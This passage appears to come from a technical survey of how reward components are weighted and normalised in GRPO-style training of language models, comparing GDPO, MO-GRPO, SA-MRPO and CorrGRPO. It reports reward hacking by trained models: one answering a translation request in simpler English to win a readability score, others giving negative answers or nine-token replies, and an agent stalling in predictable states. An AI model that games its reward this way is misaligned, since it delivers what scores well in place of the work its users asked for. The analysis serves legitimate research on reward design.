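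In a simulation, Ichihara and colleagues add a narrow score with a standard deviation of 1 to a wide score with a standard deviation of 5. With equal weights, the standard deviation of the sum, s, is √26, or about 5.1. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.20 with the narrow score and 0.98 with the wide score. The two correlations would be equal if the narrow score had five times the weight of the wide score.

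Covariance can reverse a component's effect. If the correlation between the narrow and wide scores were −0.5, the narrow score's correlation with the advantage would be −0.33. The rollouts with the highest advantages would then tend to have low narrow scores, even though the narrow score has a positive weight. The correlation with the advantage would be positive only if that weight exceeded 2.5.

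A 0/1 component with pass rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half the rollouts pass. Suppose correctness has weight 1 and format has weight 0.5, the two are independent, every problem is equally hard and the groups are large:

| Stage of training | Correct | Tagged | Correlation of correctness with the advantage | Correlation of format with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
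| Early | 5% | 50% | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Middle | 50% | 95% | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Late | 98% | 95% | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Early in training, the format reward has more influence than the correctness reward, despite having half its weight. It loses most of that influence once nearly every rollout has the format tags, and regains much of it when correctness also approaches its maximum.

Skipping GRPO's division by the standard deviation would not change any of these correlations. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that the division multiplies every advantage in a group by the same factor. It changes the size of the group's update but not the mix of components within it.

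### Spread the model can control

The model can learn to raise a component only if some repeatable behaviour, such as using easier words, earns higher scores on it. A high correlation with the advantage isn't enough. In the simulation, the wide score has a correlation of 0.98, but the model could learn nothing from either score because both are random. Over many rollouts, the updates from random scores mostly cancel, but they add noise that slows learning from the other components.

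Ichihara and colleagues' first experiment mainly tests the effect of noise. It uses a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Each of the 50 options has a fixed value, and three rewards measure that value with added noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward also has a tenth of the first subtracted from it, which makes the two negatively correlated.

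Over five random seeds, MO-GRPO, which standardises each component within the group before adding them, found a better policy faster than GRPO. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, because noise in the third reward drove its updates. Ichihara and colleagues present this as GRPO favouring the high-variance reward, but all three rewards have their highest average on the same option, so an algorithm that succeeded on the noisiest one would have succeeded on the others too. MO-GRPO did better because it let the least noisy reward count as much as the noisiest.

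Similar caution applies to *GoLongRL* (2026), which trains models on several kinds of long-document task. It concludes from the link between reward variance and gradient size that tasks with continuous scores such as F1 can dominate tasks scored by exact match. This doesn't follow if the extra variance is noise, and F1 doesn't always vary more. For a given mean, a score between 0 and 1 varies most when it is always either 0 or 1. F1 is likely to vary more mainly on prompts where exact match almost always gives the same result.

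Developers can estimate how much of the variance in a model judge's scores is noise by having the judge score the same rollouts twice. The covariance between the two sets of scores estimates the variance due to differences between responses, and the rest is noise from the judge.

### The model that stopped writing Japanese

In Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiments, the models could control one reward component very well. The researchers trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was an equally weighted sum of BLEURT, a learned measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, and jReadability, an estimate of how easy a Japanese text is to read. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of its base model, so a 50% win rate means no overall preference.

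| Base model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Judge's preference over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
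| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered BLEURT for all three models. The judge rated the GRPO translations below the base model's for Llama but preferred them for Sarashina and Qwen, so for those two models, losing some accuracy to make the text easier may have been reasonable.

When asked to translate an English sentence about how technology has changed our lives into Japanese, the GRPO-trained Llama model replied with a simpler English sentence. This response scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. The MO-GRPO model replied in Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT. With equal weights, the English response received a higher total reward than the Japanese one, 1.56 against 1.09, even though it was not a translation. BLEURT would have needed nearly five times the weight of readability to reverse that order.

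Two problems with the readability score contributed to this. It accepts English, which is a flaw in the component, and it varies more than BLEURT. On the test texts, its standard deviation was 2.2 to 3.4 times BLEURT's, depending on the model and the type of text. Those figures include differences between prompts, which GRPO removes, but readability also had the larger standard deviation throughout the Sarashina training run that Ichihara and colleagues plotted.

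An experiment on English-to-Chinese translation helps separate the effect of a faulty component from that of an imbalance between scores. With a different readability score, GRPO raised the share of Llama's outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, and the judge preferred its outputs to the base model's only 33.2% of the time. When the researchers added a large penalty for other languages, the non-Chinese share fell to 1.2% and the judge preferred GRPO's outputs 71.5% of the time. MO-GRPO's outputs were preferred 71.7% of the time without the penalty and 74.0% with it. Repairing the faulty component therefore helped about as much as rebalancing the two scores.

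Unequal spread doesn't always make one component's score fall. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Japanese with GRPO, readability rose from 0.66 to 0.69 and BLEURT stayed at 0.68. Equal influence also has a drawback if the components conflict. A test on general instructions combined two components: a reward model that tends to favour long answers and a score for matching a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to where it started. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome, but it also means training achieved very little.

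### Easy components and small weights

Even when two components vary equally, training can favour the easier one unless its weight is small enough, and the limit depends on the problem. Suppose correctness has weight 1, and a quick guess is almost never right but always earns a brevity reward, which a careful attempt never does. If the careful attempt succeeds 10% of the time, it earns more than the guess only when the brevity weight is below 0.1. If it succeeds half the time, the brevity weight only has to be below 0.5, so the limit changes as the model improves.

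Liu and colleagues tested how much a smaller weight helps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths with weight 1 for correctness and four different weights for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. These are the results with GRPO:

| Length weight | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Average over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
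| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 67.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 68.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 68.8% | 2.1% |

Halving the length weight barely changed how often responses broke the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference on AIME, the hardest benchmark, and the model still kept 95% of its responses within the limit. Accuracy on AIME rose steadily as the weight fell, so the weight may have had slightly more effect than the length figures suggest. But AIME has few problems, and each increase was only about one percentage point.

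Unequal spread alone doesn't explain the weak response. When Liu and colleagues standardised each component separately, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.5 raised AIME violations only from 0.2% to 0.8%, and a weight of 0.25 raised them to 3.9%. A more likely reason is that the length reward was easy to earn. If correctness and length have the same spread and are independent, halving the length weight lowers the length reward's correlation with the advantage from 0.71 to 0.45. Training can still maximise an easy component at the lower correlation if it continues for long enough.

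Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, found the same thing with a deliberately flawed component. It rewarded any negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative for only about 5% of their maths problems. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with weights from 0.5 down to 0.1 on this component. Smaller weights delayed the shift to negative answers, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and a correctness score of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 for training on correctness alone.

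A weight of 0.1 was small enough for a 4-billion-parameter model, with only 4.1% of its answers negative. But when Li and colleagues gave the same model a brevity reward with the same weight, its responses shrank to an average of nine tokens. It solved 21% of problems within four attempts, compared with 63% after training on correctness alone. A weight that is safe for one model or component may therefore fail for another.

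### When the weight cancels out

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is part of the reason why small weights fail. Consider four rollouts for one problem, only one of which uses the required tags. That tagged rollout is wrong. The table gives the difference in advantage between it and an untagged wrong one:

| | Format weight 0.5 | Format weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the untagged rollouts is correct | 1.04 | 0.02 |
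| No rollout is correct | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When one rollout in a group is correct, the smaller weight on format makes the tags almost irrelevant. When none is correct, only the format reward varies and its weight cancels, as the size of the reward did for the rare copied programs in *Kevin*. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so on hard problems most groups may push the model towards the tags at full strength, however small the weight is.

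Wang (2026) studied a severe case in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. The agents play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and receive 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. Wang added a small reward for prediction. At each step, the agent predicts facts about what it will observe next and receives the change in its prediction accuracy multiplied by a coefficient λ, normally 0.1. Gains and losses in accuracy offset each other, so this reward can add at most 0.1 to a game's total reward.

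Suppose every attempt in a group fails. The total reward of attempt i is

Ri = C + λ di − pi

where C is the same for all attempts, di is the overall change in prediction accuracy and pi is a penalty for invalid actions. Wang shows that if the spread of λd is much larger than both the spread of p and the tiny constant in GRPO's denominator, the advantage becomes

Ai ≈ (di − mean of d) / (standard deviation of d)

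The coefficient λ no longer appears, so reducing it does not change the update unless the developer sets it to zero or makes it so small that this condition fails.

A 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded in about 50% of games without the prediction reward and 1% with it. It learned to stay in situations it could predict, reaching perfect prediction accuracy while using up all 50 steps without finishing the task. Wang also tried λ at 0.03 and 0.01. Success ended at 0% or 1% in all three runs, and the largest advantages were between 7 and 9 with no trend. (They could be that large because the training code compared up to 200 individual steps in each group, not four totals.)

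The three runs alone don't prove that the prediction reward's coefficient cancelled. At λ = 0.01, the invalid-action penalty may have varied more than the prediction reward, and in that case the advantage doesn't depend on λ either. Wang did not log how much each contributed to the spread. Two comparisons give stronger evidence. Agents with the penalty but no prediction reward did not collapse. When Wang kept the prediction reward but removed the division by the standard deviation, success returned to 51.6%. With neither the prediction reward nor the division, success was 52.6%, so removing the division made the prediction reward harmless but not helpful.

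Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance. Success fell to 23.4%, but the agent never settled into a fixed, failing behaviour. This fits the idea that noise slows learning, while variation in reward that the model can control can lead it to learn bad behaviour.

Removing the division can cause the opposite problem. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, giving equal weight to correctness (scored from −3 to 3) and format (scored 0 or 1). The model used the right format in 76% of its test responses with ordinary GRPO and in none without the division. A model may learn a minor component such as format from groups that tie on correctness, and the division gives those groups more weight.

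### Measuring effective influence

A component's correlation with the advantage is the easiest measure to compute, because it needs only each rollout's component scores and advantage. A developer can calculate it within each group that has some spread and average the results. The measure counts noise as influence, and it can also attribute to one component the influence of others correlated with it.

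An example from Hu and colleagues illustrates this. One component has a variance of 14.17, which is 91% of the variance of the total. The other two have variances of about 0.17 each and are almost copies of each other. By the formula above, the large component has a correlation of 0.98 with the advantage, and each of the small ones has 0.31. The figure of 0.31 makes the small components look more important than they are. Dividing up the variance of the total avoids this:

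share of component i = wi Cov(ri, R) / Var(R)

These shares always add up to 1. Here they are 93% for the large component and about 3% for each of the others.

Another approach is to compare gradients. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths without using the correct answers. They used two scores, each with a weight of 0.5. The first measured how many other rollouts reached the same answer, with a small bonus for format. The second, self-certainty, measured how confident the model was in its choice of words.

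GRPO's advantage is a sum of contributions from the components, so the researchers could split the training loss in the same way. For each part, they measured the size of its gradient with respect to the log-probabilities of the tokens the model had written. They did not backpropagate through the whole network, so the measurement needed less compute. When they added the raw scores before normalising, the gradient from self-certainty was 10 to 20 times as large as the gradient from answer agreement throughout training.

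The imbalance seems to have lowered accuracy. On grade-school maths, accuracy peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5% by step 280. In a run that standardised the scores separately, it peaked at 73.0% and was still 67.2% at step 280.

Joarder and colleagues argue that the ratio carries over approximately to the model's parameters, because the same network connects both parts of the loss to those parameters. This is uncertain because every token in a rollout gets the same push from a given component. The measurement is therefore close to a comparison of the components' spreads, with longer responses counting for more, and a random score with a large spread would also register as a strong push. Measuring the gradient on the parameters and averaging it over many prompts would cancel much of the noise, but would take more computation.

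*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) introduces a measure that handles noise better. The paper's algorithm, SAC-D, learns to control simulated machines. It trains a separate Q-function for each reward component to predict how much of that component the agent will receive in future if it takes a given action now. The agent chooses actions using the weighted sum of these predictions.

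A component's influence is how much the direction of improvement for the action would change if the component were removed:

influence of component i = λ × the length of (∇Q − ∇Q without i)

Here Q is the weighted sum, ∇ is its slope with respect to the action, and λ is now a step size. A component can have a high predicted value but almost no influence if the agent will earn that reward whichever action it takes. Noise that doesn't depend on the action also has no influence, at least if the predictions are accurate, because a Q-function estimates an average.

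MacGlashan and colleagues tracked each reward component's share of the total influence during training. In a spacecraft-landing task, the penalty for crashing had a large share at first and a smaller one later, while the reward for landing had almost none early on. The weights stayed constant, so this is direct evidence that a component's influence can change under fixed weights, although the setting is very different from language models.

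In another task, a two-legged robot had to cross obstacles. The penalty for falling dominated early training, and the robot often stood still. The researchers gradually raised the weight on that penalty from 0.01 to 1. Over ten trials, the robot made more progress early in training than it did with a constant weight.

Applying this measure to a language model would take extra work. GRPO doesn't train a Q-function, and PPO's value model doesn't compare possible next tokens. Tokens are also discrete choices, so there is no slope to calculate. For discrete choices, MacGlashan and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of the actions with and without a component.

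## Does normalising each component separately solve the problem?

Separate normalisation standardises each component within the group before adding them together, so scores with a wide range no longer dominate scores with a narrow one. Ichihara and colleagues proposed it as MO-GRPO in September 2025. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed GDPO, which adds a normalisation across the batch. Both algorithms fix unequal scales, but they don't resolve conflicts between components, and they can turn a trivial difference in one score into a strong training signal.

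### The method in steps

GDPO computes advantages in three steps:

1. For each component, subtract the group's mean score and divide by the group's standard deviation. This gives each rollout a standardised score, z, on that component.
2. Multiply each standardised score by the component's weight and add the results: S = w1 z1 + ... + wK zK.
3. Subtract the mean of S over the whole batch and divide by its standard deviation over the batch.

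MO-GRPO stops after step 2 and uses no weights. In both algorithms, a component that doesn't vary within a group adds nothing to that group's advantages.

The subtraction in step 3 changes nothing, because the values of S in each group already average zero. The division stops the updates from growing as developers add components. With K uncorrelated components of weight 1, the standard deviation of S is √K, so without the division, going from one component to four would double the typical advantage. When Liu and colleagues left out step 3, some of their runs failed to converge.

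When many groups have lost their spread, this division can have the side effect of enlarging the advantages in the rest. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that with a single component, the final advantages are √(B/M) times as large as GRPO's, where B is the number of groups in the batch and M is the number that still have some spread. If only a quarter of the groups have any, their advantages are twice GRPO's.

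The sum in step 2 can also be written as

S = (w1/s1)(r1 − m1) + ... + (wK/sK)(rK − mK)

where mi and si are the group's mean and standard deviation for component i. Separate normalisation is therefore still a weighted sum, but its weights change from group to group. If all the components have the same spread in a group, the rollouts rank exactly as they do under GRPO. The maths model's correct but long and untagged answer, which got an advantage of zero from GRPO in the first worked example, would still get zero.

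Normalising each component separately lets developers combine scores without first matching their ranges, because multiplying a component's scores by ten also multiplies its standard deviation by ten. It also keeps the influence of a component with a small weight small. When one of four wrong answers uses the required tags, GRPO gives it an advantage 2.00 higher than the others, whatever the weight on format. After step 2 of GDPO, the gap is 1.00 with a weight of 0.5 and 0.02 with a weight of 0.01. Step 3 would cancel the weight only if no component except format varied anywhere in the batch.

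### Equal influence, except for correlations

Ichihara and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives the correlation between a component and MO-GRPO's advantage as the group size tends to infinity:

Corr(ri, A) = (1 + Zi) / √(K + Y)

Here Zi is the sum of component i's correlations with the other components, and Y is the sum of the correlations over all pairs, with each pair counted twice. The components' spreads, which determine influence under GRPO, do not appear in the formula. If the components are uncorrelated, Zi and Y are zero and every component has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two components, 0.58 for three and 0.45 for five. With GDPO's weights of 1 and 0.5, two uncorrelated components have correlations of 0.89 and 0.45, so the first counts twice as much as the second.

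When two equally weighted components are normalised separately, neither can have a negative correlation with the advantage. In the earlier simulation, which used GRPO, the narrow score's correlation with the advantage was −0.33 when it conflicted with the wide score. Under MO-GRPO, the correlation would be 0.50 for both scores.

With three or more components, separate normalisation can let similar ones outweigh the rest. The earlier example from Hu and colleagues has one large component and two small ones that are near-copies of each other. By Theorem 2, separate normalisation lowers the large component's correlation with the advantage from 0.98 to 0.53 and raises that of each small one from 0.31 to 0.90. The near-copies now dominate because the developer has in effect scored the same thing twice.

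The assumption of very large groups also matters when a component rarely varies. Suppose the maths model is right 5% of the time, uses the tags 50% of the time and answers each problem eight times. About two-thirds of the groups contain no correct answer, so correctness adds nothing to their advantages, while format varies in nearly all of them. With weights of 1 and 0.5, correctness should contribute four times as much variance to the advantages as format, but over the whole batch it contributes only about 1.4 times as much.

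### Do equal totals still hide a conflict?

Liu and colleagues motivate GDPO with a group of two rollouts and two components, each scored 0 or 1. These are three of the possible groups, with GDPO's advantages given before the batch step:

| Totals | First component | Second component | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
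| 0 and 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GRPO gives the first two groups the same advantages. GDPO gives the second group advantages twice as large, which Liu and colleagues consider right because its better rollout meets two criteria instead of one. Both algorithms give the higher advantage to the same rollout in each group, so they differ in how much weight each group gets. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation also distinguishes these groups, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. With more rollouts or components, though, GDPO produces many more distinct advantage values than either version of GRPO.

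The last row shows a problem that GDPO does not solve. Each rollout meets a different criterion, and the two standardised scores cancel. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO can recover such differences, and give an example with three rollouts that all total 1. The first component scores them 1, 1 and 0, and the second scores them 0, 0 and 1. But the standardised scores are

z1 = (+0.58, +0.58, −1.15)

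z2 = (−0.58, −0.58, +1.15)

These standardised scores add up to zero for every rollout, so this group gives GDPO no training signal either. The same happens whenever two equally weighted components have a constant total. One score falls by exactly as much as the other rises, so the two components have the same spread and opposite standardised scores.

Unequal weights can break the tie. If correctness has weight 1 and style has weight 0.5, the weighted total stays constant only if style varies twice as much as correctness in the opposite direction. In that case, GRPO would give every rollout an advantage of zero, while GDPO would favour the correct ones because it scales both components to the same spread before applying the weights.

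With three components, normalising each one separately can also break a tie in total reward, but not always helpfully. Suppose four rollouts score 1, 1, 0, 0 for correctness, 0, 0, 1, 0 for format and 0, 0, 0, 1 for length. With equal weights, every total is 1. GDPO gives the two correct rollouts −0.13 each and the two wrong ones +0.13 each, because a pass gets a larger standardised score when only one rollout passes than when two do.

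Normalising each component separately changes which combinations of scores get the same advantage, but different combinations can still tie because the method still reduces each rollout to one number.

### Results for tools, maths and code

Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiments covered two small models. The figures below are averages over five training runs, measured on a public benchmark of function calls:

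| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did slightly better on both measures. The results come from five runs, which is more than most papers in this area report, but the table has no error bars, and the number of steps GDPO needed to learn the format varied considerably between runs.

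In the maths experiments, which rewarded correct answers and answers within 4,000 tokens, the AIME results show the conflict most clearly:

| Model | Measure on AIME | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
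| Qwen3, 4 billion | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO in every comparison, but none of the trained models was more accurate on AIME than it had been before training. GDPO cut the smallest model's share of over-length answers from 91.5% to 6.5% with almost no loss of accuracy, while the Qwen model's accuracy fell by nearly seven points.

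Across the five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. It produced fewer over-length answers in all fifteen. The evidence for better length control is therefore stronger than the evidence for more accurate maths.

GDPO also did not stop the model from learning to maximise the easier reward first. With both algorithms, the 1.5-billion-parameter model nearly maximised the length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. The results differed later in training, when correctness with GDPO recovered and kept improving, and the longest responses kept getting shorter.

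On programming problems, the benefit depended on the number of components. With two rewards, one for passing tests and one for length, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 points on four benchmarks. A program received the length reward only if it passed every test. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward for error-free code, the two algorithms passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and fewer of its responses were too long.

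Another team, Hu and colleagues, found a smaller benefit from GDPO. They trained four programming models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on a reward with seven components. GDPO's average accuracy was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest.

### Tiny differences become full-sized

Dividing by a component's standard deviation makes a small spread count as much as a large one, even if the small spread is mostly noise. The group of four from early in training, with correctness scored 0 or 1 and style scored by a judge, shows how much this can matter:

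| Rollout | Correctness | Style | GRPO advantage | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | +0.78 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | −0.78 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | −0.95 | −1.73 |
| D | 1 | 0.3 | +0.95 | +1.73 |

A's correct answer and B's wrong one now get the same advantage, because a difference of 0.1 in style counts as much as the difference between right and wrong. If the judge's style scores can change by 0.1 when it scores the same answer twice, noise has cancelled the correctness signal for half the group. The batch step can't fix this, because it divides every advantage by the same number. A small weight on style would help, but the developer would have to know that the style score is noisy.

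Separate normalisation can magnify tiny differences in a component in any group, whereas GRPO does so only when no other component varies much in the group.

One experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests how far this can go. They used GDPO to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on correctness and a length score that fell gradually from 1 for an empty response to 0 at 4,000 tokens:

length score = 1 − (tokens / 4,000)²

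A response of 300 tokens scores 0.994 and one of 600 tokens scores 0.978. In a plain sum with equal weights, this difference would be tiny compared with the reward for a correct answer. After separate normalisation, it can count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. The trained model wrote an average of 566 tokens per AIME problem and got 5.2% of its answers right. Liu and colleagues measured 55.4% for what appears to be the same starting model, while allowing much longer answers. The experiment has no GRPO run with the same reward, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from separate normalisation, but equalising the components didn't protect correctness.

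Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of bad scores by training a 3-billion-parameter model with the length score of randomly selected responses set to zero. Correctness barely changed when 10% of scores were corrupted, but at 30%, GDPO's final correctness was 5.9 percentage points lower than in a clean run, a loss of at least half the usual gain from training. At that rate, about three-quarters of groups of four rollouts would contain a corrupted score. If the other three responses all score near 1, the corrupted one gets a standardised score of about −1.5, however short it is. Each figure comes from one run, and again there was no GRPO run for comparison.

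### Verma's four failed attempts

Verma tried separate normalisation on the Wikipedia search agent and could not make it work. Verma also calls the method GDPO, but expands the name as Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization and describes no batch normalisation. The baseline run learned successfully from a single total reward, in which the behavioural rewards depended on correctness.

| Version | Components | Outcome | Verma's diagnosis |
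|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | The original five | Failed | Dilution across components |
| G2 | Measures of search strategy | Unstable, crashed | Conflict between components |
| G3 | Strategy measures tied to correctness | Ran out of memory at about step 213, no learning | Implementation problem and no gain |
| G4 | Rewards for the added value of each action, within a budget | No learning by about step 250 | Diluted correctness signal |

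Verma's main explanation is that the components are correlated. An agent that searches well tends to answer correctly, ground its answers and make more tool calls, so Verma argues that standardising these scores separately produces updates that partly cancel. This is only partly convincing, because positively correlated scores, such as correctness and grounding, reinforce each other. Correctness and the penalty for tool calls do conflict, but they also conflict in a plain sum.

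Dilution is a better explanation. Separate normalisation gives a minor penalty as much spread as correctness. With five uncorrelated components of equal weight, correctness would have a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage. Verma draws a similar practical conclusion, that the other rewards should depend on correctness instead of counting equally alongside it.

The four runs are fairly weak evidence against the method in general. Verma didn't record accuracy for the first two, the third ended in a memory failure, and the versions differ from the baseline in more than the normalisation. The runs do show that the method isn't a reliable drop-in improvement, at least for an agent whose reward already ties good behaviour to correct answers.

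In the failed runs, the number of search turns per question became erratic and spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests treating a rise to more than 1.5 times the usual number as a warning, though that threshold comes only from these runs.

### Turning down components that are nearly mastered

Separate normalisation can give a nearly saturated component more influence than one the model is still learning. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, seven use the right format and four are correct. The standardised scores for passing and failing differ by 2.83 on format and 1.87 on correctness. With equal weights, breaking the format therefore lowers a rollout's total score more than getting the answer wrong does.

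Wang and colleagues' algorithm, SA-MRPO, reduces the weight of components that are close to their maximum. It replaces the weight w in GDPO's second step with

w × (1 − s)^γ

where s is the component's average score in the batch, as a fraction of its possible range. The exponent γ sets the strength of the effect, and γ = 0 gives GDPO.

Suppose format averages 0.96, correctness averages 0.36, and both have weight 1. With γ = 0.5, SA-MRPO lowers format's weight to 0.2 and correctness's to 0.8. A well-formatted wrong answer with standardised scores of +1.2 for format and −0.8 for correctness would then sum to −0.4, compared with +0.4 under GDPO, so training would discourage it. Wang and colleagues derive the exponent γ at which the sign changes, which is about 0.15 here.

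In maths experiments with three set-ups and five benchmarks, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on AIME, from 11.5% to 16.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Each set-up had one training run. SA-MRPO also produced more over-length answers in 10 of the 15 comparisons, though never more than 1.7%. On programming problems, it passed more tests than GDPO on three of four benchmarks and fewer on the fourth.

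A further comparison used two or three runs per method and a length reward that began to fall only after 1,024 tokens. It included SAW, which reweights standardised components according to how much each score varies relative to its mean:

| Method | Average accuracy, four benchmarks | AIME accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 8.3% | 834 |
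| GDPO | 42.6% | 22.2% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 25.6% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 28.3% | 856 |

SA-MRPO had the highest average, but its lead over SAW is about the size of the variation between runs. The GRPO result isn't a fair comparison, because that run had an extra format reward and a penalty for drifting from the original model.

The figures for the untrained model are also hard to interpret. In Liu and colleagues' tests, what appears to be the same model wrote more than 4,000 tokens on 85.6% of its AIME attempts, so it could hardly get half of them right under Wang and colleagues' 4,096-token limit. On problems from DeepScaleR, the collection used for training, correctness rose from 32.7% to 44.8% with GDPO and 53.3% with SA-MRPO. GDPO may therefore have improved the model despite the apparent drop in the table. SA-MRPO's advantage over GDPO is clearer than either method's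 advantage over no training.

The formula can also overestimate how much a component has left to gain. A component keeps its full weight if the model can never earn it or if errors in the component hold its average down. In the corruption test, however, SA-MRPO lost 2.1 to 2.7 points, compared with GDPO's 5.9. DVAO, which adjusts the weights by each component's variance, lost 10.2, nearly everything it had gained from training.

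### Keeping the sum and changing the divisor

Hu and colleagues' CorrGRPO adds the weighted components and subtracts the group's mean, as GRPO does, but divides by √(K + Y) instead of the standard deviation of the total. K is the number of components that vary within the group, and Y is again the sum of their correlations. The divisor therefore depends on how the components are correlated and is unaffected by their scales.

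Like GRPO's own division, this leaves the mix of components within a group unchanged. Rollouts with equal totals still tie, and a component with a wide range still dominates. The algorithm changes how much each group counts. When only one component varies, the divisor is 1, so small differences stay small. In the late group of four, where only style varied, the advantages would run from −0.125 to +0.075 instead of −1.31 to +0.78.

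Hu and colleagues trained on LeetCode problems with their seven-component reward and tested the models on four programming benchmarks. These are the average shares of problems solved:

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
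| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO came first at every size. The largest gain was on the LeetCode test set, where the 7-billion-parameter model solved 55 of 228 problems, compared with 36 for GRPO. But 80.7% of its programs ran without errors, compared with 85.5% for GRPO. One possible reason is that passing all the tests carries by far the largest weight, so the total reward varies widely in groups with both passes and failures. Unlike CorrGRPO, GRPO shrinks that variation to the same size as the variation from a minor difference in code structure.

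Adding CorrGRPO's divisor to other algorithms helped less, and with GDPO it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 48.9% to 48.2%. With two other variants of GRPO, it raised the average by 1.3 and 0.2 points.

The tool-calling results are weaker than they look. CorrGRPO got more complete calls right than GRPO for all three models on the test examples from the training collection, but the percentages work out to gains of three, one and one examples out of 71. It also beat GRPO by 1.1 to 3.9 points on a separate benchmark.

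The results for agent security were stronger. The reward gave one point for completing the user's task and one for resisting malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. On a benchmark not used in training, the attack success rate fell from 8.8–13.9% with GRPO to 5.5–8.0% with CorrGRPO. Both components had the same scale and weight, so the gain can't have come from rebalancing unequal ranges. Hu and colleagues did not include GDPO in the tool-calling or security tests.

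### Three continuous scores for image captions

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) applies GDPO's normalisation to training models to describe images, using three reward components that are all continuous scores. The first is the share of a caption's statements that are correct and refer to something a person could point to in the picture. The second is the share of the reference caption's facts that the model's caption covers. The third is a judge's score for clarity, fluency and coherence, which drops to zero if the caption is too long or too short relative to the reference.

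Their three benchmarks measure different qualities, which makes it harder for a gain on one to hide a loss on another. For a 3-billion-parameter model, they compare their results with those of CapRL, an earlier method:

| Method | Correct and complete (DCScore) | Useful for answering questions (CaptionQA) | Preferred by a judge (CapArena) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
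| CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
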